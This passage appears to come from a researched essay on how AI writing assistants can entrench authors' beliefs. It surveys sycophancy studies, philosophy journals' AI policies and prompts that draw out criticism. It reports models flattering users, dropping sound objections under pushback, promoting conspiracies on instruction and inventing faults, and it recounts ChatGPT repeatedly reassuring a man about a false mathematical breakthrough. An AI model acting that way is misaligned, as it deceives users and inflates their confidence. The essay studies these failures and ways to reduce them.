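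To separate the effect of writing an essay from the effect of the reasons in it, researchers could give every author the same list of reasons and randomly assign some to write the essay, some to edit a model's version and some only to read it. A second experiment could keep the method of writing the same and vary the number and quality of the reasons. In both, researchers should also record what happens when authors get stuck. An author who can't write a paragraph linking higher turnout to better policy may realise that she has no argument for the link. If the assistant writes the paragraph, she loses that warning, and her confidence could stay too high even if the drafting did nothing to raise it.

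### When the model argues against the belief

Conversation with a model can also reduce confidence in something false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The exchanges did not reduce belief in the few conspiracies that had really happened.

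Many of these people had held their beliefs for years on evidence they selected themselves, so the result gives some hope that a committed author can be persuaded. *Just the Facts* later confirmed that such conversations depend heavily on evidence and argument. An assistant that knows the literature can address the study an author relies on, which a general warning about bias can't do.

But these models had instructions to argue against the user's belief. A 2026 follow-up by Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reversed the instructions for some participants, who were initially unsure about a theory. GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and people gave higher ratings to the version that promoted the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracies.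 That safeguard would help less with the voting essay, because many accurate facts support each side.

### From quarrels and politics to a thesis

The experiments on quarrels are the least like writing an essay. A person describing a quarrel is the chatbot's only source and can leave out the other party's side. When an author argues for compulsory voting, the case against it is public, and a model trained on the published debate can raise it even if the author doesn't. Giving up a premise also differs from admitting fault to a friend, although it may be just as painful for an author who has defended a thesis in print.

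Rathje and colleagues' political topics are much closer, and the finding that one-sided facts changed opinions probably carries over to essays. It is harder to say how large the change would be, because one brief conversation raised certainty by four points, while an author may discuss a thesis with her assistant for months. The effects might accumulate, or they might fade once she has heard the arguments. None of these experiments followed people through repeated conversations about the same opinion.

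Conlon and Schwardmann's result is the best reason to doubt that ordinary assistants entrench people's views, but it may apply least to experts. Their participants had only just read about each decision, so even a sycophantic chatbot could tell them something they had overlooked. A philosopher who has worked on compulsory voting for ten years already knows that fines for not voting are hard on the poor, so hearing it again gives her little reason to change her mind. She could still learn something from a new argument in her favour, or from a sign that an independent judge finds her reply to the objection convincing. If the assistant would have approved of almost any competent reply, its approval gives her no such sign and shouldn't make her more confident.

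## Philosophers and other scholars who write with AI

None of the experiments on essays or confidence tested professional scholars with a thesis to defend. But philosophers have begun to write with AI assistants, and one article has prompted a public debate among them about the practice.

### An article written mostly by Claude

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. The thesis came from Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved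 the drafts, while Claude did the rest.

The journal lists Goldstein as the author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* (roughly, "Should philosophers use more AI?"), reports the editor-in-chief's explanation that the publisher, Wiley, doesn't accept AI systems as authors.

An objection to the thesis could have entered this process at four points. Goldstein could have thought of it while focusing the topic, Claude could have raised it while drafting, Goldstein could have noticed it while reading a draft, or the journal's referees and editors could have raised it in review. In the first three cases, Goldstein, who had chosen the conclusion, also had the final say on whether the article answered the objection, because he approved the drafts. The referees and editors made that decision only in the fourth case.

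The same is true of an article that a philosopher writes alone. But Claude can supply a fully worded reply to an objection, so the author only has to decide whether it is good enough. Trouche and colleagues expect people to be lax in evaluating anyone's argument for a conclusion they already accept, and a supervisor reading a draft that defends his own thesis is in that position. The comparison with a PhD student is also a little generous, because in philosophy the student usually brings the thesis and the supervisor attacks it.

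According to Svensson, Goldstein also provided a report on how he and Claude worked. Such a report is most useful if it records which objections Claude raised that didn't make it into the article, which ones Goldstein overruled, and whether Claude gave way for a good reason. Readers can't learn any of this from the published text.

The fourth point is less safe than it used to be. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals and that philosophers have also found AI-written referee reports. If one model drafts the argument and another drafts the report on it, the first sceptical human to read the article may do so only after it is published.

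Less than two weeks after Goldstein's post, the journal prohibited AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the reasoning that Seth Lazar, an associate editor, shared. According to that reasoning, journals spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few ways to identify talent. This reason concerns careers, and it would apply equally to an AI-written article that treated every objection fairly.

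Rich Eva, Nicholas Hadsell and Kyle Huitt instead argue in *Publishing Robots* for publishing excellent philosophy by AI if at least one human sponsors each manuscript, which they call the Sponsorship Model. How much protection a sponsor gives would depend on who it is. Someone who supplied the thesis, as Goldstein did, adds no independent judgement of it, while a sponsor who rejected the thesis but still thought the paper worth publishing would add a good deal.

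### How much philosophy contains AI text

Goldstein's openness is unusual, so other cases are mostly found with software that detects AI prose. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, Noichl (2026) ran the open-source detector MELD on papers from two respected journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and from two large archives of philosophers' work. About 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026 scored above his threshold.

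He set that threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1 per cent of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. At this setting, MELD catches 99.7 per cent of the AI writing in its developers' own test texts. If it flags 12 per cent of papers and both rates hold, the true share is (0.12 − 0.01)/(0.997 − 0.01), or about 11 per cent. But Noichl suspects that MELD does less well on text from the newest models. If it caught only 70 per cent of AI text, the true share would be 0.11/0.69, or about 16 per cent. He notes in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that the figure varies with the detector and the threshold.

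The two journals contributed at most 568 of the 11,954 published papers in the sample, so the estimate mostly describes papers whose authors put a copy in an archive. It should not be taken as a figure for the most selective journals.

Other fields indicate the scale, though nobody has measured them in the same way. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, reports that Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang found AI writing in 29 per cent of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, and none before 2023. Julian Nyarko found some sign of AI in 9 of 273 top law review articles from 2025, according to Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write … law review articles* (2026). Nyarko used Pangram, a commercial detector whose developers report one false alarm in 10,000 texts. At Noichl's false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about three of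 the nine articles could have been flagged wrongly.

These counts don't measure entrenchment. Noichl looked for any text that a model had generated, edited or translated, so a paper that a German philosopher translated with ChatGPT counts the same as one like Goldstein's. The counts also miss a philosopher who asks a model for ten objections, trusts its answer that nine of them fail, and then writes every word herself.

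### Is a model like a colleague?

Before the recent wave of AI-assisted papers, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, asking how they think critically and what they thought of language models. The philosophers did not find the models useful as critics. They felt the models lacked what the researchers call *selfhood* (memory, beliefs and consistency) and *initiative* (curiosity and a readiness to raise something unasked).

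The models available at the time of the interviews are long out of date, and assistants now have memory and can work on their own for long stretches. The complaint about selfhood still has some force, though, because a critic needs a view of its own to maintain when the author pushes back. Memory hasn't solved this problem, since a model with memory of the author may be more likely to agree with her.

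Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at Southampton, thinks that, other things being equal, we may ask a model to do whatever we may ask a person to do. *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg, 2026) lists the uses he would allow, which include transcribing interviews, suggesting cuts and raising objections to his thesis. He regards these as ancillary to the author's main job. His principle rules out having a model write an article and taking the credit, because it would be wrong to do that to a human ghostwriter. The author also remains responsible for the model's errors, as she would for an assistant's.

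This is hard to fault as a principle about permission, but it doesn't cover how useful the pushback is. That depends on the model and on how the author asks, just as it would depend on which colleague she chose.

Daniel Kaufman doubts that talking with an AI is comparable to talking with other philosophers, which he considers an essential part of the work. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, he complains that colleagues in the best-staffed departments, where they might consult two dozen people, now prefer to work "alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT". He is more forgiving of philosophers in small departments with two or three overworked colleagues.

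With that concession, the dispute about the nature of philosophy becomes the earlier question of what the assistant has replaced. Kaufman gives no figures on how often philosophers replace a human critic with a model, and nobody else seems to have measured it.

### Assenting to a text and producing one

Eric Schwitzgebel, whose work with Ellis found that philosophical training offers little protection against rationalization, has a different worry. In a blog post that Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes at length, he argues that journals should reject AI-written submissions because of *meta-evidence*, or evidence about how good the evidence is. Readers have little time and can't check everything, so it helps them to know that an expert chose these words and thought the view worth the effort. He doesn't claim that an argument gets worse because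 a machine wrote it.

Schwitzgebel thinks an author who reads a model's draft and agrees with it gives readers much less of this assurance, because "nodding along while reading something" is very different from generating a text. One reason is that an author can easily let an approximate word stand once it is on the page, instead of searching for the right one. The other is that experts respond to distinctions they couldn't list if asked, so they can't check a draft for everything that would have shaped their own wording.

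Suppose a model writes, in the voting essay, that a fine "encourages" people to vote. If the author had written the sentence herself, she might have hesitated over the verb, since a fine compels people, and that might have led her to the objection about a right to abstain. As a reader, she passes over it. Röttger and colleagues' participants seldom edited the AI's paragraphs, which suggests that people often accept a model's wording, but the participants were members of the public writing about politics for a study, and philosophers might be more particular.

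Several philosophers replied in the comments at Daily Nous. Dale Miller agreed that human authorship helps him choose among unpublished papers, but argued that acceptance by a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the text. A commenter called Grumpy Logician answered that papers vary a great deal even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees. Both could be right about different readers. Neither commenter discusses the effect on the author, who gets no meta-evidence from her own name on the paper.

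Another commenter had fed Claude half-finished papers out of curiosity. When a passage in the result was hard to follow, the commenter had no confidence that it made sense at all, and realised how much they had always trusted human authors. The problem is worse for an author who accepts a model's draft, because if she can't follow a step that leads to her own conclusion, she may assume the step is subtle and leave it in.

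Schwitzgebel says he isn't arguing for a total ban on models in philosophical writing. His argument gives writers some reason to avoid accepting a model's answers to objections, but no reason to avoid asking it for objections.

### Who gets the credit for an objection

Journals have had to turn these disagreements into rules. *Ethics* published its policy in December 2025, and Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reproduces the guidelines. Under the policy, an author who presents a model's list of objections as her own commits plagiarism. She must disclose the tool and how she used it. She may also need to look for a human source, because an objection may come from someone whose work was in the model's training data. If she can't find one, the editors suggest a note such as "I first became aware of this objection through the use of ChatGPT".

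Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, had earlier proposed that authors also cite a model for any *rebuttals* to objections. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, one commenter thought disclosure was not enough. The commenter argued that an author defends and improves her thesis by answering objections, so if she has a model answer the objections it raised, she is handing over the work that readers most expect her to do. Brian Weatherson, another philosopher, thought the proposals already asked too much, since graduate students get suggestions from their advisers all the time and normally thank them in general terms.

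The two sides are arguing about credit, but the commenter's distinction between objections and rebuttals is also the right one for entrenchment. A model that raises an objection may show the author something she missed. If it then rebuts the objection for her, she can end up more confident than before without having found out whether the rebuttal works.

The rule about sources could help with this. An author who traces the objection about fines to a philosopher who has defended it for years will read the whole case, including responses to her own reply, instead of a model's two-sentence version. But the rule also gives her a reason to leave the objection out, because including it requires a disclosure and perhaps an afternoon in the library, and the editors warn that content that doesn't originate with the author may count for less.

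The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS 2026) is much stricter, because it holds that philosophy is "conducted by persons, for persons" and aims at understanding. Authors must declare all use of AI in conceiving, researching and writing a paper. The editors strongly discourage using it to generate arguments or summarise other people's work, and the more an author does so, the more likely they are to reject the paper without review. Authors may use it early on to compile a reading list. Referees may never use it to formulate a report.

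An objection is an argument, so an author who asks a model for one presumably takes a risk under this policy. But the policy also requires authors to give the exact wording of their prompts when they use AI for more than something simple like translation. Readers would learn more about entrenchment from those prompts than from any detector, because they could see whether an author had asked "What is wrong with this argument?" or "How can I answer critics who say the fine is unfair?"

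Such rules work only if scholars disclose their use of AI. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophy's debates about AI have neglected the structural problems facing scholars who use it openly. One such problem is that, under the policies above, disclosure may count against a paper and undisclosed use is hard to detect. A commenter at Daily Nous cites a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of about 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance.

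*Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a one-time pilot prize in the philosophy of mind that the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer alongside its traditional one. Authors may use AI, but they must remove anything that would reveal whether they used a model, or which one, so the judges will have to judge the essays by their arguments. The results won't show whether AI made the essays better or more one-sided, because authors choose which prize to enter.

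### Breakthroughs that weren't

Outside universities, some people have used chatbots as their only colleague. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, *The New York Times*, 2025) describes the best-documented case, that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto. Brooks began talking with ChatGPT about pi, and over three weeks and some 300 hours he became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with enormous practical consequences. He had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him each time.

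Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to a different assistant, Google's Gemini, which rated the chance that it was real as close to zero. This seems to have worked because he was starting again without the three weeks of agreement, not because Gemini was a better critic. When the reporters had Gemini and Claude pick up his conversation with ChatGPT partway through, both carried on much as ChatGPT had.

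By September 2025, enough people believed they had made a scientific breakthrough with an LLM's help that a LessWrong contributor who writes as eggsyntax addressed them in a post, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. The post first asks them to take seriously that they may be mistaken, because far more people have been fooled in this way than have made a real discovery. It then advises them to give the idea to another leading model in a fresh conversation and ask it for a critical assessment.

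Professional scholars have advantages that Brooks lacked, since they know the literature and have usually had papers rejected. But Brooks asked for a reality check fifty times, as a careful author would think to do, and the AI he asked had already sided with him.

### Why philosophy gets fewer corrections

Brooks and ChatGPT made claims about numbers and codes that a mathematician or a working computer could show were false. In mathematics generally, a proof either is complete or has a gap, and proof-checking software such as Lean, which verifies every step, will reject a proof with a gap however much the author wants it to work.

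Philosophers can borrow some of this. Pensatura, the philosophical research system that Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes, uses Lean to check formalised arguments. But consider what Lean could do for the voting essay:

1. The state may require whatever is necessary to give citizens an equal say.
2. Compulsory voting is necessary to give citizens an equal say.
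3. So the state may require citizens to vote.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a proof checker would pass the argument. Opponents dispute only the premises. Someone who believes in a right to abstain denies the first premise, and no calculation will settle that disagreement. The second is partly factual, and researchers could investigate that part by comparing countries, but they would still need to agree on what an equal say is.

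When a philosopher is wrong, the correction nearly always has to come from another person who finds a premise implausible and can say why. It may take years to appear in print, and the author can usually find a reply. Kaufman goes further and says that no significant philosophical subject has escaped credible disagreement over millennia. On this view, Goldstein's stated goal of discovering "new, important truths" (quoted in Linacre 2026, *Philosophically speaking*) mistakes what philosophy is for.

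One reader replied on the same page that this is a selection effect. Philosophers once asked whether matter consists of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning, and those questions left philosophy as people learned how to answer them. This is a good defence of philosophy's record, but it also makes the present problem clearer, because if questions leave when somebody finds a test for them, the ones that remain have no test. Another reader pointed out that philosophers do prove things in logic and parts of the philosophy of science, so an author in those areas has more to check her conclusions against than a moral philosopher does.

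In a third reply, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggests that philosophy accumulates results of another kind. Philosophers know which objections each theory of mind faces and which formulations have failed, even if they may not know which theory is true. Mapping these objections and failures is laborious and partly mechanical, and he expects AI to excel at it. Such a map would help an author who doesn't know the standard objections, but she would still have to judge for herself whether her answer to one of them succeeds.

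A contributor to Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) compares a good philosophy paper to a proof, which is valuable for the understanding it gives readers, no matter who wrote it. The comparison holds for readers who can tell that the paper is good. In mathematics, readers have an independent way to check whether a proof is good.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters for an author's confidence. Suppose a mathematical check passes 95 per cent of correct results and 5 per cent of incorrect ones. An author who is 50 per cent confident in a result should become 95 per cent confident if it passes, because the pass multiplies her odds by 19. Now suppose an assistant finds a moral argument convincing 80 per cent of the time when its conclusion is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. These two rates are guesses,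 but assistants did overpraise moral reasoning far more often than chemistry. The assistant's approval multiplies her odds by only 1.33, so it should raise her confidence from 50 to 57 per cent. If she trusts it as much as the mathematical check, she will be 95 per cent confident, which is 38 points too high.

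## Prompts and tools that draw out criticism

An author can't change an AI assistant's training, but she can change what information it has about her and how she words her request. Researchers have mostly tested such changes on factual questions and personal advice, so the effect on an essay about compulsory voting is partly a guess.

### Leaving out the author and her opinion

Sharma and colleagues' assistants commented more warmly on a text when the user claimed to have written it. The author can remove this cue by presenting the draft as someone else's:

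> A student wrote this essay for a seminar on democracy. How well do its reasons support its conclusion?

An author who presents her essay as someone else's should choose the supposed writer with care. Models in Shapira and colleagues' experiments followed an unsupported claim less often when it came from a neutral third party than when it came from the user, but an apparent expert swayed them more than either. An essay by "a leading political philosopher" might therefore get more deference than her own. Pretending to dislike the essay is no better, because stated dislike made the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested more negative.

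The request can also reveal her opinion. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, started with 40 yes/no questions that have no clear answer, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They paired each with ten assertions, which varied in how certain the speaker sounded and in whether the opinion belonged to "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them, and two models graded the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. The scores rose with the speaker's certainty.

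For the voting essay, "I'm convinced that the state should fine people who don't vote" becomes "Should the state fine people who don't vote?" A model can also do the rewording. Dubois and colleagues report the effects in log odds. The table converts these into percentages by assuming that half the replies exceeded a given sycophancy score before the change.

| Change | Replies above that score afterwards |
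|---|---|
| A separate model rewords the assertion as a question | 16% |
| The same model rewords it, then answers | 27% |
| The model is told to answer "without being sycophantic" | 35% |
| "I believe" becomes "the user believes" (separate comparison) | 44% |

The last row is weak evidence about hiding authorship, since "the user believes" still identifies the opinion as the user's. The grading may also favour questions, because a reply can hardly agree too much with someone who has expressed no opinion. A low score therefore doesn't show that the reply contained a good objection.

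Some questions invite agreement too. In Parikh's tests, models answered yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71 per cent of the time, and to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48 per cent of the time. Ending a statement with "maybe?" drew more agreement than ending it with "right?" in 103 of 106 models, by 27 points on average. This may be partly because "maybe" makes a claim easier to accept. But an author who writes "The argument works, maybe?" to sound open to criticism could well receive less criticism as a result.

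### Asking for the objection before the verdict

The author can also control the order of the reply:

> State the strongest objection to this argument. Explain whether the argument survives it. Only then say how good the argument is. If you find no serious objection, say so.

A prompt can ask a model to give its reasoning before its verdict. A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so a verdict in the first line can't draw on reasoning further down. Models that reason privately before replying should gain less from this prompt. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on chip-design code, asking for the reasoning first produced the largest improvement of any change. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Liu and Shah that models were poor at finding flaws when they reviewed a whole paper, but did better when asked specifically for errors.

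Both results concern mistakes that somebody can check, but it may not be possible to check an objection to compulsory voting. The last sentence of the prompt matters because the chip-design reviewers rarely missed a bug but often rejected correct code.

### Adding a rival thesis and starting afresh

Kim and Khashabi found that models judged two answers better side by side than when a user argued for one of them in conversation. The author could therefore submit her thesis with a competitor:

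> Essay A argues that the state should require everyone to vote. Essay B argues that voting should stay voluntary but become easier. Which makes the better case, and what is the weakest step in each?

Naming an alternative seems to make models less likely to agree. When Parikh's question mentioned both the names Luna and Willow, the rate of yes answers fell from 48 to 31 per cent, apparently because models more often declined to rank them.

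The comparison is fair only if the rival essay is good, and an author who writes it herself may not try very hard. She could instead use an essay by a real opponent and have one model summarise both essays at the same length, so that differences in prose matter less. She should then repeat the request with the order reversed, in case the model favours whichever essay comes first.

Each review should take place in a new conversation with memory switched off. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user made models more agreeable, and stored memory of earlier work on the essay also identifies the user as its author. The prompt should not mention earlier work either. "What is the weakest step in this section?" is better than "I've fixed the section on fines. Does it work now?", which reveals who wrote the section and what answer the writer hopes for.

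A new conversation also loses any good objections raised in the old one. The author can keep a list of them, paste one into the new conversation as a stranger's comment, and ask whether the draft answers it.

### Standing instructions and steering

Many assistants accept a standing instruction that applies to every conversation. With Naveed and Fain's "objective" version of such an instruction, answers matched users' stated views on 54.8 per cent of benchmark questions, down from 71.7 per cent. But an assistant that agrees less may also be slower to accept a good reply from the user.

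Shapira and colleagues attribute deference to a user's false claim to a failure of *in-context updating*, the same general process by which a model accepts a sound correction. They tested this on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each, they identified 1,000 weights (numbers the model learned in training) that supported deference to users, and set them to zero. Llama then gave in on 37.5 per cent of questions, down from 57.4 per cent, and its general abilities changed little. It also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, although the examples used to choose the weights had included no such sources. When they chose the weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as before.

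They also measured how often the models' critiques of arguments were positive. One instruction began "Try to avoid being overly agreeable" and told the model to point out problems gently. A firmer one told it to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". For *activation steering*, they calculated how a model's internal activity changed when a user suggested a wrong answer. They then added a multiple of that difference to the model's activity as it finished reading a new prompt.

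| | Positive critiques, Llama | Positive critiques, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| Gentle instruction | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| Firm instruction | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| Activation steering | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| Deference weights set to zero | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| Random weights set to zero | 63.6% | 59.1% |

All these percentages are consistent with a sample of 22 arguments. If the sample was that size, the gentle instruction cut Llama's positive critiques from 12 to 3 and Qwen's from 11 to 6, while steering removed only one from each. Setting random weights to zero, which should have almost no effect, added two to each, so steering's effect could not be distinguished from noise.

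Removing the deference weights didn't reliably make the critiques less positive either. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deference to false claims and praise for users' work share a mechanism. Their account may therefore better explain why an assistant drops its objection to the fine than why it overpraises the essay.

The gentle instruction lowered Llama's score on a broad test of academic knowledge from 57.0 to 35.9 per cent. The instructions made larger commercial models defer less to reliable sources as well as to users. They also helped little when users gave reasons for a wrong answer, and authors defending an essay nearly always give reasons. Llama agreed with such users 89.7 per cent of the time with no instruction, 79.2 per cent with the gentle one and 89.5 per cent with the firm one.

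### Tools built to challenge the writer

*Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a writing tool that at first lets GPT-5.6 only ask questions. A student submits an essay and picks one of two critics. "Reviewer #2" asks four questions, about the claim, reasoning, counterarguments and scope. The "Confused Reader" asks two questions about what a newcomer wouldn't follow. The prompt forbids the model to rewrite the essay or call any part of it weak. On the voting essay, Reviewer #2 might ask why higher turnout among poorer citizens would change what politicians do.

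The student has to answer a question before getting any advice on how to revise. A simple program checks that the answer has at least 18 words, includes a word such as "because" and is relevant to the question. GPT-5.6 then judges whether the answer addresses the point. After two failed attempts, the tool accepts any genuine effort of at least ten words.

Bi and colleagues tried Reviewer #2 on sample essays but haven't yet run a controlled test with students. One risk is that a committed author, asked by the tool to defend her argument, may persuade herself as she writes the defence. The tool also asks exactly four questions about every essay, so the number of questions doesn't show whether an essay is weak.

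Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research proposed in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) that AI should act as a provocateur that critiques people's work. Sarkar's *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (2025) demonstrates a prototype with a fictitious user writing a business proposal. She reads the sources and builds an outline before the software drafts anything, which fits Zhi and colleagues' finding that late help brought in more opposing arguments. Short comments called *provocations* then suggest alternatives, fallacies and counterarguments. The user may dismiss them, and Sarkar considers this a success if she understands her work well enough to do so confidently. But an author attached to her thesis may dismiss a good objection just as confidently.

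*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested provocations with 24 people on a task other than writing. Participants used AI-suggested criteria to shortlist charity proposals or films, and half of them saw a provocation beside each suggestion. This half made comments that the researchers classed as critical thinking, such as noticing what their criteria left out. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their overall scores for reflection and trust or in the variety of their shortlists. They also took almost the same number of actions in the software (155 and 152).

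People who saw provocations agreed less strongly that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong. This was one of many questions, so the result may be due to chance. Or they may have assumed that software which criticises its own suggestions had already found the problems.

A classroom study of another tool, VISAR, comes closer to essay writing. *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026) reports that students who used visual planning more handled counterarguments better, while those who regenerated AI drafts more often wrote weaker arguments. Stronger students may plan more, so the study doesn't show that planning with the tool caused the better handling of counterarguments.

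### What developers measure and train

OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and Anthropic has measured it in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of an automatic classifier that checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Because the rate varies so much by subject, the overall figure is a poor guide to how sycophantic Claude would be about a philosophical essay.

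To look for the effects of training, Parikh tested four families of open models whose developers release copies from different stages. None of the copies resisted "right?", although many newer commercial models do. In one family, a stage of preference training increased the effect of a stated opinion from 19 to 42 points. Parikh suggests that commercial developers may have added a step that the open models lack, but can't identify it.

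*Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers of a paper by Dubois and colleagues, suggests that developers could tell their models to reword assertions as questions before answering. This would also help authors who never think about how they phrase a request.

### Criticism made to order

An assistant that flatters when asked for praise may also invent faults when asked for criticism. In the voting essay, it might object that the law would force people to choose a candidate, when the law proposed in the draft would only require them to turn out. The author could waste time answering this objection or weaken a sound argument to avoid it.

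The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Balani and Panda's model disparaged sound results when the prompt demanded brutal criticism, and the chip-design reviewers often rejected correct work. But *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, found that they invented minor flaws but no critical ones, and that some caught more real ones than human reviewers did. The task may explain part of the difference. A reviewer writing a full report can include small complaints, whereas one that must accept or reject can express them only by rejecting the work.

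Sound criticism is also useless if the author ignores it, as many of Wolfe and Britt's students did, or switches to a milder assistant. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the objective version, but they couldn't change versions, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have switched.

An author who tries several prompts and keeps the most favorable assessment is also selecting evidence. She can guard against this by settling on the prompt's wording before she sees any reply, and by writing down what she will do about each serious objection.

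### Testing whether a critic can tell good from bad

Criticism, like the praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured, should depend on the quality of the work. An author can test this by giving an assistant arguments whose quality she already knows.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a large test of this kind using 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They made one clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors, which ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the paper. They then counted how many of these errors each of 12 AI reviewers caught and how many false complaints each made about the clean copies.

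The choice of model mattered most. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9 per cent. A 978-line prompt raised Claude's rate to 53.3 per cent and Gemini's to 37.3 per cent, but hardly improved GPT-5.5's. An author using a model that misses many errors may therefore gain more by changing models than by refining her prompt. Most of the reviewers had false-positive rates below 10 per cent.

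She could run a small version of this test herself:

1. Collect about ten short arguments that both she and a knowledgeable opponent consider sound.
2. Make a copy of each with one serious flaw. A sound passage might use turnout before and after a country introduced fines to argue that fines raise turnout. The flawed copy would use the same figures to conclude that fines improve government.
3. Submit every version in a new conversation, using the same wording each time.
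4. Count how often the assistant reports a serious flaw in the flawed versions and in the sound ones.

Suppose a harsh critic objects to nine of the ten flawed arguments and eight of the ten sound ones. Because it objects to both kinds almost equally often, its objection should raise the author's estimate of the chance that her argument is flawed only from 50 to 53 per cent. A quieter critic objects to six flawed arguments and one sound one. It misses more flaws, but its objection should raise the same estimate from 50 to 86 per cent. These rates are rough with so few arguments, so she should pay attention only to large differences.

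Repeating the test with a harsher prompt shows whether harshness improves the criticism. The prompt has made the assistant a better critic if it objects more often to flawed arguments but not to sound ones. If it objects more often to both, it may only have become more negative.

Planted flaws can make a critic look better than it is. *RTLReviewBench* found that artificial bugs hid how often reviewers missed real ones, and recommends using real defects where possible. The author could test a critic on her own old, unpublished drafts that a referee had refuted. Errors of reasoning may be harder to find than wrong numbers. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several review systems caught only 27 per cent of the errors planted in the findings, results or conclusions of 115 papers, but that system ran on a small model.

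The test also needs flaws that both sides recognise. The author and her opponent disagree about whether citizens have a right to abstain, so they can't agree on whether an argument that depends on that right is sound. A critic could pass the test and still give the objection too little weight.

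## Adversarial collaboration with AI

People who disagree about whether an argument is sound may still agree on how to test part of it. In an *adversarial collaboration*, they state the disagreement, choose a test, write down in advance what each result would mean for each side, appoint an arbiter and publish together. Language models can now take over some of these roles, which could help an author who has nobody to argue with.

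### A joint experiment about Linda

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, used the method on a dispute about how people judge frequencies. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Some estimated how many of 100 people like her are bank tellers, and others estimated how many are both bank tellers and active feminists. Earlier studies had found higher estimates for the feminist bank tellers, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

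Kahneman thought people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. Hertwig thought some people take "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean the two groups added together, as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list. They agreed to test the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which makes that reading unlikely. Hertwig predicted the error would disappear, while Kahneman predicted it would remain. Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

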